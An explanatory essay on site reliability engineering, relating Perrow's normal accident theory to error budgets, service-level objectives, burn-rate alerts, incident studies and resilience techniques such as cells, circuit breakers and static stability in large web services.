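# Site Reliability Engineering and Normal Failure: What Internet Operations Show About Living With Accidents in Cloud-Served AI

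## What do "normal accident" and "site reliability engineering" mean?

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is a way of running large software services, such as web search or email, on the assumption that some part of them is always broken. The software engineers who practice it set an explicit target for how much failure users will tolerate, and spend much of their effort containing and repairing failures instead of trying to prevent them all. The practice developed at Google in the early 2000s. Other internet companies have since adopted the name and much of the method, including companies that now serve AI models from the cloud.

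In 1984 the American sociologist Charles Perrow published a theory of what he called normal accidents, based on nuclear plants, chemical works, ships and aircraft. Its premise was that a large system will fail however hard its operators try. Some researchers on internet services later adopted this premise but drew a much more optimistic conclusion from it.

### Perrow's theory

Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Four failures combined there. Perrow recounts in *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, that three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together they baffled everyone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water as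 they had been trained to, and over half of the core melted.

On this account, two properties of a system make such an accident possible. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned and hidden ways. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999) gives an example from shipping. A tanker on the Mississippi grazed a sunken wreck, which gashed the hull where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then along a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had intended to connect the oil tank to the engine room. Perrow stresses that interactions like this are rare even in the most complex systems.

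The other property is tight coupling, which means that a system lacks the slack, delay or substitutes that would stop a failure in one part from spreading quickly to others. In a tightly coupled plant, the process cannot pause while operators think, its steps must happen in a fixed order, and only the spares that the designers provided are of much use. A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails, people understand why but cannot stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can usually find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

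Perrow considers accidents inevitable where both properties are high because every part can fail, including the procedures and the people, and no one can foresee every combination of failures. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts, and many more groups of three or four. Designers add safeguards against the failures they can think of, but each safeguard is another part that can fail. Sooner or later, two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw. In a loosely coupled system, the operators then have time to work out what is happening, whereas in a tightly coupled one the damage spreads before they understand it. Perrow writes that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," and he calls these accidents normal in the same sense, meaning that they are inevitable even if they are rare.

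He calls this a system accident and distinguishes it from the far more common component failure accident, in which failures follow an expected sequence and somebody could have prevented them. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents because, he says, people made large and avoidable mistakes in each case.

An online shop can illustrate the difference in software. Suppose the disc that stores the shop's orders fills up. The database cannot write new orders, the checkout page shows an error, and sales stop until somebody frees some space. An alarm at 80% full would have prevented the outage. This is a component failure accident because any engineer could have predicted this sequence of failures.

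Now suppose that the disc is fine. The checkout sends each order to a fraud-checking program that runs on ten machines. One engineer has arranged for the checkout to ask again, up to twice, if no answer comes within a second. Another has arranged for a watchdog program to take any slow machine out of service. Both are sensible precautions. One busy evening a bad network cable slows one machine, and the watchdog removes it. The other nine take over its work and slow down a little, to just over a second. The checkout now asks two or three times about every order, the load on the nine machines more than doubles, and the watchdog removes them one after another until none is left. Nothing broke except a cable. Each precaution worked as its author intended, and together they took the shop down. If nobody had thought about the two of them together, that is a system accident. (Once the engineers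 have written it up, the same chain is an expected sequence, and a shop that suffers it next year has had a component failure accident. The line moves with what the designers know.)

That shifting line is also a weakness in the theory, because somebody did foresee Three Mile Island. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced the cooling water after a relief valve failed, the same error later made at Three Mile Island. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the core was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the Three Mile Island reactor, wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants, but no warning had gone out when the accident happened. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) recounts this and replies that warnings are always plentiful, noting that the regulator received some 2,000 event reports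 a year and that the ones that mattered stood out only afterwards. This is a fair defence of the operators, but it is less convincing for the company, which had a memo describing the specific error.

Engineers have also objected to the word "inevitable", on different grounds. Perrow concludes that some systems with the potential for catastrophe need drastic redesign or scaling back, and that society should abandon others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this too pessimistic. They accept that backup devices add complexity and sometimes cause accidents, but point out that redundancy is almost the only remedy Perrow considers. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, or loosen its coupling. They can limit harm without foreseeing every cause, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing every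 way it might sink. Perrow grants part of this, noting that air traffic control became safer when separation rules and narrow routes loosened its coupling.

### The parts of a web service

The online shop has most of the parts of a large web service, and engineers have standard names for them. A request is a message from a user's browser or app asking for something, such as a page or a payment. Servers are the machines, usually many identical ones, that answer requests. A dependency is any other service that a server needs to answer a request, as the checkout needs the fraud check. A timeout is the longest a server waits for a dependency before giving up. A retry is a second attempt at a request that got no good answer. The control plane configures and directs the machines doing the work, and it includes the shop's watchdog. A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world, which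 the operator tries to keep independent of other regions. A release is a new version of the software or its settings that engineers put into service. In a canary release, they first give the change to a small share of machines or users to see whether it does harm. A rollback returns the service to an earlier version.

Web services are tightly coupled because requests succeed or fail within seconds, leaving no time to deliberate. This puts them near the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart. Engineers have to plan spare servers and second regions in advance, and Perrow counts such designed-in buffers as a mark of tight coupling, not as slack. Rollback is the most obvious feature that a chemical plant lacks, since engineers can often withdraw a bad release in minutes but cannot reverse a reactor explosion.

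### From fault tolerance to expecting failure

The first good numbers on why commercial computers fail came from Tandem Computers, which built machines with duplicated parts so that a spare could take over at once. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) examined the 166 failures that Tandem's customers reported over seven months on more than 2,000 systems. He excluded early problems with new products and failures of discs that had no duplicate, which left 107. Administration (operation, maintenance and system configuration) accounted for 42% of these, and software for 25%. Hardware accounted for 18% and the environment for 14%, according to *NonStop Trends and Wins*, an account of the study in the trade magazine Connect2NonStop. Gray estimated that about 50,000 hardware faults had occurred in the period and that fewer than one in a thousand had interrupted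 service. Duplication had therefore largely dealt with hardware faults, leaving administration and software as the main causes of failure. The share for administration is probably too low, because Gray thought that only about half of all failures were reported to Tandem and that operators were less likely to report crashes they had caused.

In the error logs of several dozen systems, he also found 132 software faults in which one copy of a program had stopped and a second copy had tried the same operation again. The second copy failed only once. He inferred that most bugs that survive testing depend on temporary conditions, so a restart gets past them. The sample is small and comes from one program, but restarting is still the first remedy most engineers try. He also found conflicting evidence about change. Leaving out early-life failures, maintenance caused a third of the outages, which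 is a reason to leave a working system alone. But another Tandem study traced a high percentage of outages to known bugs whose fixes nobody had installed yet. Canary releases and rollbacks work around this conflict by letting engineers change a system often while risking little of it at a time.

Gray also separated reliability (not doing the wrong thing) from availability (doing the right thing in time). The standard formula for availability is

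$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

where MTBF is the mean time between failures, counted here as running time, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. Gray's picture of an ordinary large system of the day supplies numbers: it failed about once every two weeks (336 hours) and took 90 minutes to come back.

| | MTBF | MTTR | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
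| Ordinary system, 1985 | 336 hours | 90 minutes | 99.56% | about 39 hours |
| Repair time halved | 336 hours | 45 minutes | 99.78% | about 19.5 hours |
| Time between failures doubled | 672 hours | 90 minutes | 99.78% | about 19.5 hours |

The last two rows agree exactly, and would for any starting numbers. Halving MTTR and then multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by two gives the same expression as doubling MTBF.

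Recovery-Oriented Computing, a joint project of Berkeley and Stanford in the early 2000s, built a research programme on that equivalence. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) argued that the Tandem approach no longer suited the web, where companies changed their software weekly and bought the cheapest hardware they could. About 1% of Google's machines had memory faults in a year, a negligible rate for one computer but more than one failure a week across some 8,000 machines. Citing Perrow, Brown and Patterson wrote that large servers are complex and "reasonably-tightly-coupled", the kind of system in which he predicts unexpected interactions, so outages are inevitable. They proposed concentrating on detecting and repairing failures quickly, and rehearsing the repairs on the live system, because recovery code that nobody exercises tends to have bugs.

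Fox (2002), in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, called hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". He argued for working on repair time partly because engineers can measure it. A manufacturer may quote 120 years between failures for a disc, and few customers own enough discs to check that figure, but they can verify a one-hour repair time in an hour. He also argued that short outages hurt less. eBay had a single 280-minute outage in April 2002, and Fox pointed out that a six-minute outage every week would have given about the same availability (312 minutes of downtime over a year) without making the news. Short outages do seem less harmful for an auction site, but the availability formula doesn't capture this because it counts every minute of downtime equally.

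At Google, Ben Treynor Sloss turned a similar attitude into a job. The *Preface* to Google's 2016 book credits him with the term "site reliability engineering" (SRE); the "site" was originally google.com. SRE is "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations function", he told Niall Murphy in the interview *In Conversation*. Operations staff had traditionally looked after systems by hand. Google's services grew faster than its workforce, so manual work would eventually have taken up all the staff's time, and Treynor Sloss required SRE teams to spend at least half their time on development. He describes the same two routes to availability that appear in the formula, and says that Google uses both. When software makes the repair, most failures last milliseconds. A person typically needs at least two minutes just to respond, and a service that is up 99.999% of the time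 can be down for only about five minutes a year. The amount of failure that a target allows, which Google calls the error budget, also determines how freely developers may launch new features.

So Perrow and the reliability engineers agree that complex, tightly coupled systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Perrow concludes that society should do without some of these systems, while the engineers conclude that repair should be quick. Much of this difference comes from how much harm a single accident does. Someone whose search fails can search again, but repairing a breached reactor quickly doesn't undo the harm to people downwind. Google's engineers recognize this limit. The *Preface* excludes software for nuclear plants, aircraft and medical equipment from the book's scope, and Treynor Sloss, who thinks 100% is the wrong reliability target for basically everything, makes a possible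 exception for pacemakers. Lost data, wrong answers that people act on, and irreversible actions by AI agents fall between a failed search and a failed pacemaker. Which of these failures can operators tolerate, and which must they prevent?

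## How does an error budget decide how much failure to accept?

Once a service's operators decide that its users can tolerate some failures, they have to decide how many. Google's engineers agree in advance on a limit and on what the team will do when failures exceed it.

### Indicators, objectives and agreements

*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book, defines the main terms. A service-level indicator (SLI) is a measure of a service, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for an indicator over some period, such as 99.9% of requests over 30 days. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with customers that sets consequences, usually a refund, for missing a target. The error budget is the amount of failure an objective permits, or 100% minus the target. A 99.9% objective leaves a budget of 0.1%.

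Companies usually promise customers less than they aim for. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) gives the example of a service with an internal objective of 99.95% and a contract for 99.9%. The gap gives engineers a chance to fix a problem before the company owes customers money.

Engineers refer to targets by their number of nines, and each extra nine cuts the budget to a tenth.

| Target | Downtime allowed in a year | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Failures allowed in 2.5 million requests |
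|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours | 7.2 hours | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes | 2,500 |
| 99.99% | 52.56 minutes | 4.32 minutes | 250 |
| 99.999% | 5.26 minutes | 26 seconds | 25 |

Google mostly counts failed requests instead of minutes, because its services run in many places at once and are almost never down everywhere.

Dependencies make these targets harder to meet than they look. Suppose a web page needs thirty other services, each of which is up 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the rest. The chance that all thirty are working is

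$$0.999^{30} \approx 0.970$$

so the page is down for about 21 hours in 30 days even if its own code never fails. A rule of thumb at Google is that a dependency should have one more nine than the service that needs it. With thirty dependencies even that is too little, since 99.99% each gives only 99.7%.

The same arithmetic determines how fast repairs have to be. A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for 52.56 minutes a year. If it has five dependencies, each with 99.999% availability, they use up about 26 of those minutes and leave about 26 for the service's own failures. If the team expects one full outage a year and three that each reach a fifth of the users, the total is equivalent to 1.6 full outages, so each outage can last about 16 minutes. If the alarm takes two minutes and an engineer needs five more to start work, about nine minutes are left for the repair.

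### The case against 100%

Google's *Embracing Risk*, another chapter of the book, argues that aiming for 100% reliability makes a service worse. An improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, partly in spare machines and partly in the time of engineers who could have been building features. Users also can't tell the difference, because someone whose phone works 99% of the time will see about one attempt in a hundred fail whether the service is up 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. Google measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, so when a service fails less often than that, users can't distinguish its errors from their provider's.

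The chapter also prices an extra nine. Suppose a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% rescues 0.09% of the requests:

$$\$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0009 = \$900$$

If the improvement costs more than $900, the company should not make it.

This works well for advertising, where a failed request loses a known amount of revenue. It leaves out customers who give up on the service after a bad day and any loss that falls on users instead of the company. The comparison with phones is also incomplete, because phones fail one at a time and a person with a dead phone can borrow another, whereas a service outage can affect everyone at once. Google does adjust its targets to the users. In 2006 it set a lower target for YouTube than for its business products because YouTube was still changing quickly. An outage in business email, by contrast, stops work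 at every company that relies on it.

### Spending the budget

Developers want to release new features quickly, and the engineers responsible for reliability want fewer changes, because every release might break something. The error budget gives them a way to settle the argument. Product managers set the objective for the quarter, and the monitoring system measures what the service achieves. As long as budget remains, developers may release. When it runs out, releases stop and the team works on testing and reliability. Teams usually make an exception for urgent security fixes and for repairs to whatever used up the budget.

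For example, if the target is to serve 99.999% of a quarter's requests successfully, the budget is 0.001%. An incident that fails 0.0002% of them uses a fifth of it. Outages the developers did not cause, such as a network failure, also count against the budget. Google reports that developers who can see the budget shrinking ask for more testing themselves, because they don't want to lose their next launch.

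Google makes this conditional on the reliability team having the authority to stop a launch. According to the chapter, a team that is struggling to release may also loosen its objective, which enlarges the budget. That is reasonable if the old target was stricter than users needed, but it also means that a spent budget holds back releases only as long as managers want it to.

### Burn-rate alerts

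Engineers set alarms on how fast a service is using up its error budget, because a team that checked only at the end of the month would find out too late that it had exceeded its budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* begins with a simple alarm for a 99.9% target, which goes off whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes. This alarm could go off 144 times a day on a service that was still meeting its target.

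The better measure is the burn rate, which compares the current failure rate with the rate that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the period:

$$\text{burn rate} = \frac{\text{failure rate}}{1 - \text{target}} = \frac{\text{share of budget spent} \times \text{length of period}}{\text{time taken to spend it}}$$

With a 99.9% target, a steady failure rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1, and the budget lasts all 30 days. A total outage is a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes. Google suggests waking an engineer when the service uses 2% of its budget in one hour. A 30-day period has 720 hours, so that is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4. The table gives Google's three suggested starting points.

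| Budget spent | In | Burn rate | Failure rate at a 99.9% target | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | Call an engineer at once |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | Call an engineer at once |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | File a ticket for the next working day |

A total outage sets off the first alarm in about 52 seconds, while errors that use up the budget slowly still produce a ticket within days. Google also checks a shorter window, five minutes for the one-hour alarm, so that the alarm stops soon after the failures do.

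This stops working at very high targets. A total outage uses up a monthly 99.999% budget in 26 seconds, and many monitoring systems take longer than that between two measurements. Engineers can meet such a target only by designing the service so that a total outage is very unlikely. If they first give a release to 1% of users and it fails for everyone in that group, the budget lasts 43 minutes instead of 26 seconds.

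### Taking Chubby down on purpose

Google treats an availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. It sets a maximum because users rely on the service they actually get, whatever the company has promised. Ross and Rensin describe a service with a 99% target that happens to run at 99.99% for six months. One night it goes down for a few hours. The engineers have left their pagers on their desks, which the 99% target allows, but customers are furious because they have built their own systems on the assumption that the service is always up.

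This happened at Google with Chubby. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes it as a service for locks and small amounts of reliable storage. Programs spread over many machines use a lock to agree on which of them may do something, such as change a file. Google ran a version of Chubby with copies around the world, and it failed so rarely that other teams wrote programs that could not work without it. When it did fail, those programs failed too, often in ways the public could see.

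Google responded by deliberately taking Chubby down in any quarter when it had done better than its target, according to Marc Alvidrez, a Google engineer writing in the 2016 book. Any team that has come to depend on Chubby too heavily then finds out early, while the dependency is new and easier to remove.

Google does something similar with a set of test servers that were never meant for real services. Their support team had a full business day to respond, yet experimental services that used them gradually became critical, and an outage of a few hours caused widespread alarm. Once a quarter, the servers' owners now send a warning and then, for several hours, block nearly every service that uses the servers. They lift the block early if it causes a major problem. Afterwards they get a list of the services that should not have been there, and they help the owners of those services move them.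 Ross and Rensin give no figures for how many later outages this prevented, but the list is useful in itself because it identifies dependencies that nobody had declared.

The method suits internal services whose operators can warn everyone and restore service quickly. It would be much harder to justify for an emergency telephone line, where even a planned outage could lead to someone's death.

### What the count leaves out

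An error budget counts failures but doesn't measure how bad each one was. Google gives the example of a contacts app in which one bug stops some profile pictures from loading and another shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both bugs could produce the same number of errors, but Google says it would be right to take the whole service down while engineers fix the second. Doing so gives up availability to prevent a worse failure, which amounts to setting a budget of zero for leaking private data.

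The count also leaves out how long each outage lasted. Niall Murphy, who co-edited the 2016 book and later became one of the sharper critics of its methods, says in *What SRE Could Be* (2022) that engineers have no good way to distinguish one 100-minute outage from a hundred one-minute outages. Fox preferred short outages for eBay's shoppers, but a hundred short outages would be far worse than one long one for an hour-long calculation that has to restart after every interruption.

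A single percentage also doesn't show which users were affected. If a service fails every request from one user in a thousand for a month, and those users are as active as everyone else, it still meets a 99.9% target. Ross and Rensin give an example in which a month with a serious outage scores better than a month in which the service worked correctly. The service has three large customers, each entitled to a million requests a day. In one month, a customer's faulty app sends twice its quota for two days, and the service correctly rejects the two million extra requests, so the success rate is 97.8%. In another month, an engineer installs an empty quota file and locks out all three customers for 12 hours, and the success rate is 98.3%.

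Engineers can fix part of this by measuring more carefully. They can leave out requests over quota, or track each large customer separately. For speed, they look at the slowest requests as well as the average. In one Google example, a service typically replies in 50 milliseconds, but 5% of requests take twenty times as long.

Other failures never appear in the server's records. Crous, Roth and Hurd, in *Product-Focused Reliability for SRE*, note that a server may count an empty reply as a success, or count a request for a report as successful once the job has joined a queue, even if no report ever appears. They recommend measuring from the user's own device or following a task through to its result. But data from devices arrives 15 minutes to an hour late with a few percent missing, and a single end-to-end objective can take months of engineering. They therefore reserve these methods for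 whatever matters most to users, such as sending mail, and accept simpler measurements for the rest.

### Rare, large outages

Better measurement helps less with outages that almost never happen. A service that runs perfectly except for one ten-hour outage every five years would meet a monthly 99.9% target in 59 months out of 60 and use up nearly fourteen months' error budget in the remaining month. The team could measure the service for four years before the outage and see no sign of the risk.

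Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, builds a broader objection on this problem in Surfing Complexity's *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich*. In 1931 Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, published a study of thousands of workplace accidents. For every major injury, he found 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many people concluded that reducing minor accidents would also reduce major ones. Hochstein thinks error budgets rest on the same assumption. Small incidents change the numbers from month to month, so a team that works from its budget fixes the causes of those incidents. If large outages have different causes, this work does little to prevent them.

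His evidence against Heinrich comes from a textbook by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone six years without an injury or incident before it exploded in 2010. One study found that airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a lower risk of passenger deaths, and another found a similar pattern in Finnish construction. None of these cases concerns software, and the airline result may partly reflect how readily each airline reports its incidents. They show that a good record on small failures doesn't guarantee a good record on large ones, but not that the two are unrelated in web services.

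The near miss at Davis-Besse suggests that small incidents can warn of large ones if somebody studies them closely. An error budget would have recorded very little there, because the useful information was in what the operators had done, not in the damage. Hochstein recommends looking for such signals, including near misses that affected no customers and passing remarks from colleagues, and giving engineers time to investigate them.

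A defender of error budgets could reply that they are meant to set the pace of releases, not to predict disasters. That is a good answer for Google's original scheme, but a weaker one for the Alex Hidalgo handbook that Hochstein quotes, which claims that budgets show a team its "biggest risk factors". Google itself has started to look beyond past incidents. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on using safety engineering to anticipate outages, including those in which no component fails.

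Even as a rule for releases, the budget leads to strange results after a very large outage. Murphy has seen a team use up its budget for the next twenty years, which at 99.99% would take an outage of seventeen and a half hours. Nobody would stop releasing software for twenty years, and Murphy says the right response is not well understood. He suggests that teams should be able to adopt objectives without budgets.

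### Services that do not fit

Murphy also doubts that objectives suit every system. To use them, engineers must sort each event into success or failure and then calculate the ratio. This is easy for a web page that either loads or doesn't, but harder for a data pipeline whose output may be late, incomplete or slightly wrong. He mentions a service that produces one report a day for a company's finance chief. A 99.9% target would allow that service one failure in 1,000 days, so the team would need nearly three years to learn whether it had met the target.

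Google describes the same difficulty in services with little traffic. A service that gets ten requests an hour handles 7,200 in 30 days, and a 99.9% target lets it fail seven of them. A single failure uses 13.9% of the budget and, at a burn rate of 100, sets off an alarm. (Google's text gives 1,000, apparently a slip.) Engineers can add artificial requests, combine several small services into one objective, or lower the target. But artificial requests may all succeed while real ones fail, and a combined objective can hide the complete failure of one small service.

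Murphy still much prefers objectives to the earlier practice of reacting to every failure as if the target were 100%. He thinks the main benefit of objectives is that they let an organization decide deliberately which failures it can ignore. But he complains that the profession has little evidence for the levels it chooses. Most teams settle between three and four nines, and he knows of no model that explains why that is the right amount for their users.

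### Capping a single disruption

Financial regulators in the UK also assume that services will fail, but they limit the length of a disruption instead of setting an error budget. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority require banks, insurers and some other firms to identify their important business services, such as making payments, and to set an impact tolerance for each. The tolerance is the most disruption a service can suffer before customers are intolerably harmed or the financial system is threatened. Firms must set it as a length of time and may add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. The rules took effect in March 2022, and since 31 March 2025 firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

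The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires financial firms to analyse their tolerance for disruptions to their computer systems and set recovery times for each function, taking account of how critical it is. Like the British rules, it leaves each firm to work out its own figures.

A bank's service can stay within its error budget and still breach its impact tolerance, or do the reverse. Suppose a payment service has a 99.9% yearly target, which allows 8.76 hours of downtime, and an impact tolerance of two hours. A single three-hour outage is well within the budget but breaches the tolerance, and by then some customers may have missed a rent payment or a house purchase. If the service instead fails for two minutes every day, it never comes near the tolerance, but its downtime adds up to more than twelve hours over the year, which exceeds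 the budget.

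## How do services keep running while parts of them are broken?

Most faults in a large web service never affect its users, so they don't use up any of its error budget. Engineers often explain this using an essay about hospitals.

### From hospitals to web operations

In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, argued that every complex system contains faults, each too small to cause an accident alone. Removing them all would cost too much, and people can rarely tell beforehand which ones will matter. The system therefore normally runs in degraded mode, with some parts broken or some functions switched off. A catastrophe requires several faults to combine, and the system's defences usually prevent that. Operators also keep the system safe by constantly adjusting it. They move staff and equipment to where they expect demand, prepare ways to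 retreat, and cut back early when performance drops.

Cook gives almost no data for these claims. The claim about combined faults is close to true by definition, since any accident in a system with defences involves at least one defence that didn't work. The claim about degraded mode is more informative, because an observer could visit a hospital or a data centre and find it false.

In a 2009 blog post, *How Complex Systems Fail: A WebOps Perspective*, the operations engineer John Allspaw called the essay required reading for anyone running a website. He worried about Cook's point that change introduces new forms of failure, because operations teams liked to use it to justify refusing changes. He wanted them to work with developers to make each change less risky. *Web Operations* (Allspaw and Robbins, 2010) reprinted the essay for engineers, and Allspaw wrote in his introduction that when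 he first read it, he was convinced Cook had written it about their field.

Cook later studied software companies. In a London conference talk, *Working at the Center of the Cyclone*, Cook (2018) said that ordinary firms deal with one to five acknowledged incidents a day, many of which customers never notice. Fewer than half of the incidents that he and his colleagues saw came from the latest release, so undoing that release would not have fixed most of them. He also called mean time to repair "nonsense". One team had told him that its repair time that morning was 37 minutes, but its account of the incident began with the system behaving strangely a couple of weeks earlier. This complicates Fox's argument that engineers should work on repair time because they can measure it. They can still measure how long users went without service, but the fault may have been there much longer. Cook did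 not say how many firms or incidents his figures came from.

### Drifting toward the boundary

If a system can run with many faults, its operators may not notice when it has too many. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen modeled how this happens in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), and Cook used the model in his lectures. Rasmussen pictured work as moving within three boundaries. The organization goes broke if work crosses the first, the staff are overloaded if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both pressures move the work toward the accident boundary.

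Layers of defence make the drift hard to see, because nothing happens when one layer lapses. Before the ferry accident at Zeebrugge in 1987, people in different departments had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, mostly to save time or money. None of them could see the combined effect. Rasmussen describes the same pattern at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Perrow had blamed those two accidents on large, avoidable mistakes, which Rasmussen attributes to years of ordinary cost pressure.

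Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, applied the model to software in *The Operations Gradient*. An organization usually keeps some margin between its normal operation and the point where it thinks failure begins. Brooker writes that a long run without failures makes this margin look wasteful, so managers shrink it. They widen it again after an accident, but the memory fades, and correcting the margin this way requires an accident. Brooker would rather give operators a regular say in how hard the company runs its systems, because they see the near misses.

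Rasmussen doubted that a wider margin would help for long, because people tend to use up whatever safety they are given. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. Brooker is less sure that people do use up their safety margin. Roads have become much safer since researchers made that claim about drivers, and skiers don't seem to take many more risks when they wear helmets. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation, but the pressures Rasmussen described were built into it, so it shows that his account is consistent, not that companies behave this way.

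### What engineers did in three near misses

In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange company IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare incidents. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* is named after the snowstorm that trapped many of them there.

In one incident, engineers setting up a single test server changed the installation instructions to fetch the newest version of Apache, the program that answers web requests. An automatic updater, working properly, began applying the new instructions to several hundred other servers, where the new Apache would not start. The servers failed in batches, and the monitoring tools failed too because they also needed Apache. The site stayed up on a handful of machines that still had the old version because their updaters were broken, an example of what Cook calls a latent fault.

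In another case, a program that collects logs slowed down, and the backlog eventually held up the main server. An audit tool on that server wrote every command to the same log, so each command the engineers typed to investigate the problem hung until the tool timed out. Even simple commands took minutes. The report calls this a strange loop, meaning that people have to use the broken thing to repair it.

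Every incident came from an unexpected interaction between faults that had existed for weeks or months. Queues and spare capacity absorbed the trouble at first, then ran out. The engineers worked from incomplete mental models of their own systems and corrected those models as they went.

The report also claims that all such platforms would stop working within a year without constant attention from engineers. This is plausible, but the report gives no data for it. The companies also picked their own cases, choosing ones in which engineers had prevented a full outage. These cases are good evidence of how people rescue a service, but they don't show how often people fail to.

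### Techniques for partial failure

Cook's description of how systems are doesn't imply that anyone should design them differently. A hospital manager could agree with all of it and respond by hiring more nurses. But Cook also told the London audience that "you build things differently when you expect them to fail", which is closer to a design principle. He was mainly talking about building an organization that can recover. Engineers at the large internet companies use several techniques to apply the same idea to software.

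The oldest technique is redundancy, which means running more machines than the work requires. AWS divides each region into Availability Zones, groups of data centres with separate power that stand far enough apart for one storm not to hit them all. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes services spread over three zones, any two of which can carry the full load. That takes 50% more capacity than the work needs. In general, surviving the loss of one zone out of $n$ requires extra capacity of

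$$\frac{1}{n-1}$$

so two zones need 100% extra and four need 33%. Redundancy is no help against a fault that every copy shares, such as a bad release. For its virtual-server service, EC2, AWS therefore installs a new version in different zones on different days, which makes releases slower.

Load shedding means refusing some requests during an overload so that the rest get an answer in time. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and 1,500 arrive each second. If it accepts them all, the queue grows until every user gives up before getting an answer, and the server's work is wasted. If it immediately refuses 500 each second, it can answer the other 1,000 in time. Engineers have to decide whose requests to refuse. Mendiratta, in *Enhancing Reliability Using Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding at Netflix*, describes letting requests that a viewer has just made take capacity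 from less important traffic. Load is also hard to judge. *Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book, warns against measuring it in requests per second, because some requests take far more work than others.

A circuit breaker is code that stops calling a dependency after too many failures. The caller then gets an immediate error instead of a long wait, and the dependency receives less traffic. After a while, the breaker lets a few calls through to test whether the dependency has recovered. A breaker can also cut off a dependency that mostly works. If a database keeps its records on ten groups of machines and one group fails, about 10% of calls fail, and a breaker that trips at 10% turns this into a total outage. Mike Haken of AWS, quoted by InfoQ (2025), says that Amazon therefore fits breakers to the parts of a dependency that are likely to fail together, rather than to the whole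 dependency. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022) answers "maybe" and tells engineers to work out first which problem they have.

Engineers can also divide a service into cells, which are complete copies that each serve some of the customers and share as little as possible. With 20 equal cells, a fault that stays inside one reaches 5% of customers. AWS does something similar with its zones, and gives the arithmetic for a fault that its health checks don't notice, so that requests keep going to the bad zone. If a request passes through $N$ services and each picks one of three zones at random, its chance of avoiding the bad zone is

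$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^N$$

For five services, the chance is about 13%. If the request stays in the zone where it started, the chance is 67% however many services it passes through. This means running several environments instead of one, which AWS thinks is worthwhile only for basic services that many others rely on.

Static stability means that a service keeps running on its last known state when it loses its control plane. Launching a virtual server on EC2 takes several steps, including finding a physical machine, attaching storage and issuing credentials, and any of them can fail. Keeping an existing server running is much simpler. AWS stores the routing information that a machine needs on the machine itself, so the servers on it can still send and receive traffic when the control plane is down. That information may become out of date during the outage, so a customer who tightens a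 security rule may have to wait for it to take effect.

The spare capacity in the zones follows the same principle. Launching new servers after a zone fails would be cheaper, but AWS's *Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* (2022) advises against relying on this for large failures. The launch needs a working control plane and free machines in the other zones, and either may be missing during such a failure.

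Finally, a service can drop optional features. A shop can sell things without showing reviews, and a map can show a route without traffic. Somebody has to decide in advance which features are optional, and developers have to write each page so that it works without them.

### Do these techniques loosen coupling?

Cells, circuit breakers, static stability and optional features loosen coupling in Perrow's sense, because each lets one part stop without stopping the parts around it. Load shedding also loosens coupling to some extent. It keeps excess demand from making requests fail that the service could have answered, though it can't add capacity.

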